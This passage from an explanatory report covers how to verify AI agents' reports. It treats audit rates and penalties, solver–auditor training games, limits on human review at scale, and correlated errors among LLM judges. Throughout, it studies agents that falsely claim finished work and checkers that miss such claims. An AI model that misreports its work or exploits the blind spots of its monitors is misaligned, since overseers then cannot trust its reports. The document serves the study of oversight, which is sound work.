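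Unreliable audits weaken the case for combining random audits with severe penalties. According to *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019), possible disputes over an audit's findings favor contracts with limited penalties and no random audits. This is relevant to AI because model judges make many mistakes, so severe penalties would sometimes fall on honest reports.

How often to check can also depend on what the agent reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who may lie to an agency to qualify for a benefit. The agency must audit claims with higher payments more often, and may not need to audit those with the smallest payments. An orchestrator could likewise check "I read all 100 files" much more often than "I read 60 of them" if the first claim brings a larger reward.

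### Where the threshold applies

The formula fits training fairly well. Suppose a training program gives a reward of 1 for an accepted report of completion, 0.2 for an honest admission of a gap, and −1 for a false report that a check exposes. For an agent that has left work unfinished, *g* is 0.8 and *F* is 1.2. If the grader compares more than 40% of these reports with the trace and always spots the false ones, admitting the gap earns more on average than claiming completion. Below 40%, training would favor false claims.

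It can also fit routing, if an agent loses future jobs when it is exposed. The agent's owner then bears the loss and has a reason to fix or retrain the agent. The agent's behavior doesn't change until someone does that, but the orchestrator benefits as soon as it sends the jobs elsewhere.

Within a single task, it's much less clear that the formula applies. The agent has no money to lose, and the job usually ends before any penalty could change the model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly call an agent "incentivized" toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, and they don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. Instructions that mention rewards or deadlines changed how agents reported in *DECEPEVAL*, so telling an agent about audits might help. But *g* / (*g* + *F*) can't predict how much,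 since the agent may not be weighing gains and losses.

Training the checker as well creates another problem. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a game between a solver, which may give a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor, which earns a reward for catching one. When neither side can do better by changing its own behavior, the share of honest answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

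With values of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, that share is 60%. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula. A heavier penalty makes fewer audits necessary, and the auditor does fewer because it finds less to catch. Agarwal and colleagues also show that this balance isn't generally stable, so training may not settle there.

Das and colleagues, by contrast, prove that heavier penalties can only help the party that pays for the audits. The two results are compatible because the agency in their model commits to an audit rate in advance, whereas the auditor in the other game decides whether to audit as it goes. A developer can get the benefit of commitment by having an ordinary program randomly select which reports to audit and training the auditor only to judge them.

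Agarwal and colleagues instead adjusted the rewards during training. In their experiment, one copy of a small coding model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that exposed a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards as training progressed. Wrong answers fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses, counting declined answers as responses. With fixed rewards, the share stayed at about 60%.

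On a separate benchmark, the adaptive version gave wrong answers to 57% of problems, compared with 84% for one of the fixed versions. But it also declined to answer far more often and solved fewer problems. Each version was trained only once, so the experiment is only a first indication that adaptive rewards help.

### More reports than people can check

Many organizations require a person to approve an agent's work before it takes effect. *The Responsibility Vacuum* argues that this approval stops working at scale. A reviewer can take real responsibility as long as the number of decisions that need approval each day is no larger than the number the reviewer can properly understand. When there are far more, the reviewer still signs, but does so because automated tests passed. The paper calls this a responsibility vacuum, because nobody has both the authority to approve the decision and the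 capacity to understand it.

Suppose 300 sub-agents each submit one piece of work a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. In eight hours, one person can review 48 pieces, or 16% of them. Reviewing all 300 would leave 96 seconds for each. An approval is recorded the same way whether the reviewer read the work carefully or glanced at it.

The paper argues that more automated tests make the problem worse. Looking at a passed test is quicker than reading the code, so reviewers with more test results would spend less time on the code and gradually lose their familiarity with it. Like any completion gate, the tests also cover only what someone thought to specify.

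Automated checks can nevertheless raise the capacity to verify work when they settle a question completely. Nobody needs to review a file copy after a program has confirmed that the right data is in the right place. If such checks settle a share *s* of the decisions, the reviewer has to understand only the rest, so

(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *H*

With 300 decisions and a capacity of 48, checks would have to settle the other 252, or 84%. The data-governance text similarly concludes from its inspection formula that improving the detection rate or choosing better targets does more than adding auditors, and that automated checks improve detection at almost no extra cost per item. Reboot, the code translation system, worked roughly this way, with a person handling only the escalations that another agent couldn't resolve.

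Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Responsibility Vacuum* defines capacity as a person's understanding of the decision, so no automated check could add to it. That may be the right standard for deciding whom to blame, but a user who mainly wants correct files can accept a reliable check that no human has reviewed. The claim that tests crowd out careful reading is about behavior, which the paper doesn't measure. Reboot's translations also failed many hidden tests, so a check can show less than it appears to.

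The paper limits its argument to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would do serious harm, and offers three options. An organization can slow the agents down to a pace that people can follow. It can make someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of single decisions. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability as an organization. Tomašev and colleagues would reserve human attention for uncertain and critical cases, since people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit. They also warn against keeping a person in the chain merely to take the blame.

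### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

Much automated checking relies on language models, which can make the same mistakes as the agents they check. If a checker misses 20% of false reports, two checkers with independent errors would both miss only 4%. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, they both miss

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each misses alone. If ρ is 0.5, that is 12%, so the second checker removes less than half of the remaining errors. If ρ is 1, it removes none.

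The same problem affects a single checker, so its detection rate has to be measured on false reports the agent actually produces. A checker built on the agent's own model might catch most planted errors and still miss many of the agent's real ones. StateAct's checker, for example, tended to repeat the main agent's mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another company reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Treating each judge's vote as independent evidence made one system look significantly better than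 another in up to 28% of comparisons where a more careful test found no significant difference.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the precaution more directly. It measured how consistently two judges made errors on the same claims, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. A large Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies, scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. Of the 124 claims that both the large Qwen model and Gemma got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. Adding an auditor from another model family brought no clear improvement in this study.

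A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors of one of these decision models, and handing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents had met specific requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some judges accepted partial evidence as full success, while others added demands that weren't in the requirement. But the low overlap doesn't prove that the judges err independently. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors, two independent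 judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would have an overlap of only about 5%.

A check that uses different evidence is probably more reliable than having another model read the same text. A program that counts bytes at site B can't repeat an agent's misreading of a status page, and a test that triggers the flaw in file 73 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. If only model judges are available, the orchestrator can at least record which ones tend to be wrong together, as Feng and colleagues' method does for agents, and give their agreement less weight.

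These measurements need repeating whenever an agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that an unchanged judge's error rate can depend on which version of an agent it is judging. Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient toward the failures of a Claude agent, and GPT-6 Sol favored a GPT-4o agent, but GPT-5 mini was biased against that GPT-4o agent. Combining four judges canceled some of these errors, but the result still depended on how the study counted ties, which occurred in 27% of conversations. Counting ties as rejections kept the error in the measured gap between the two agents to at most 2.7 percentage points, while counting them as acceptances exaggerated the gap on retail tasks by 8.3 points.
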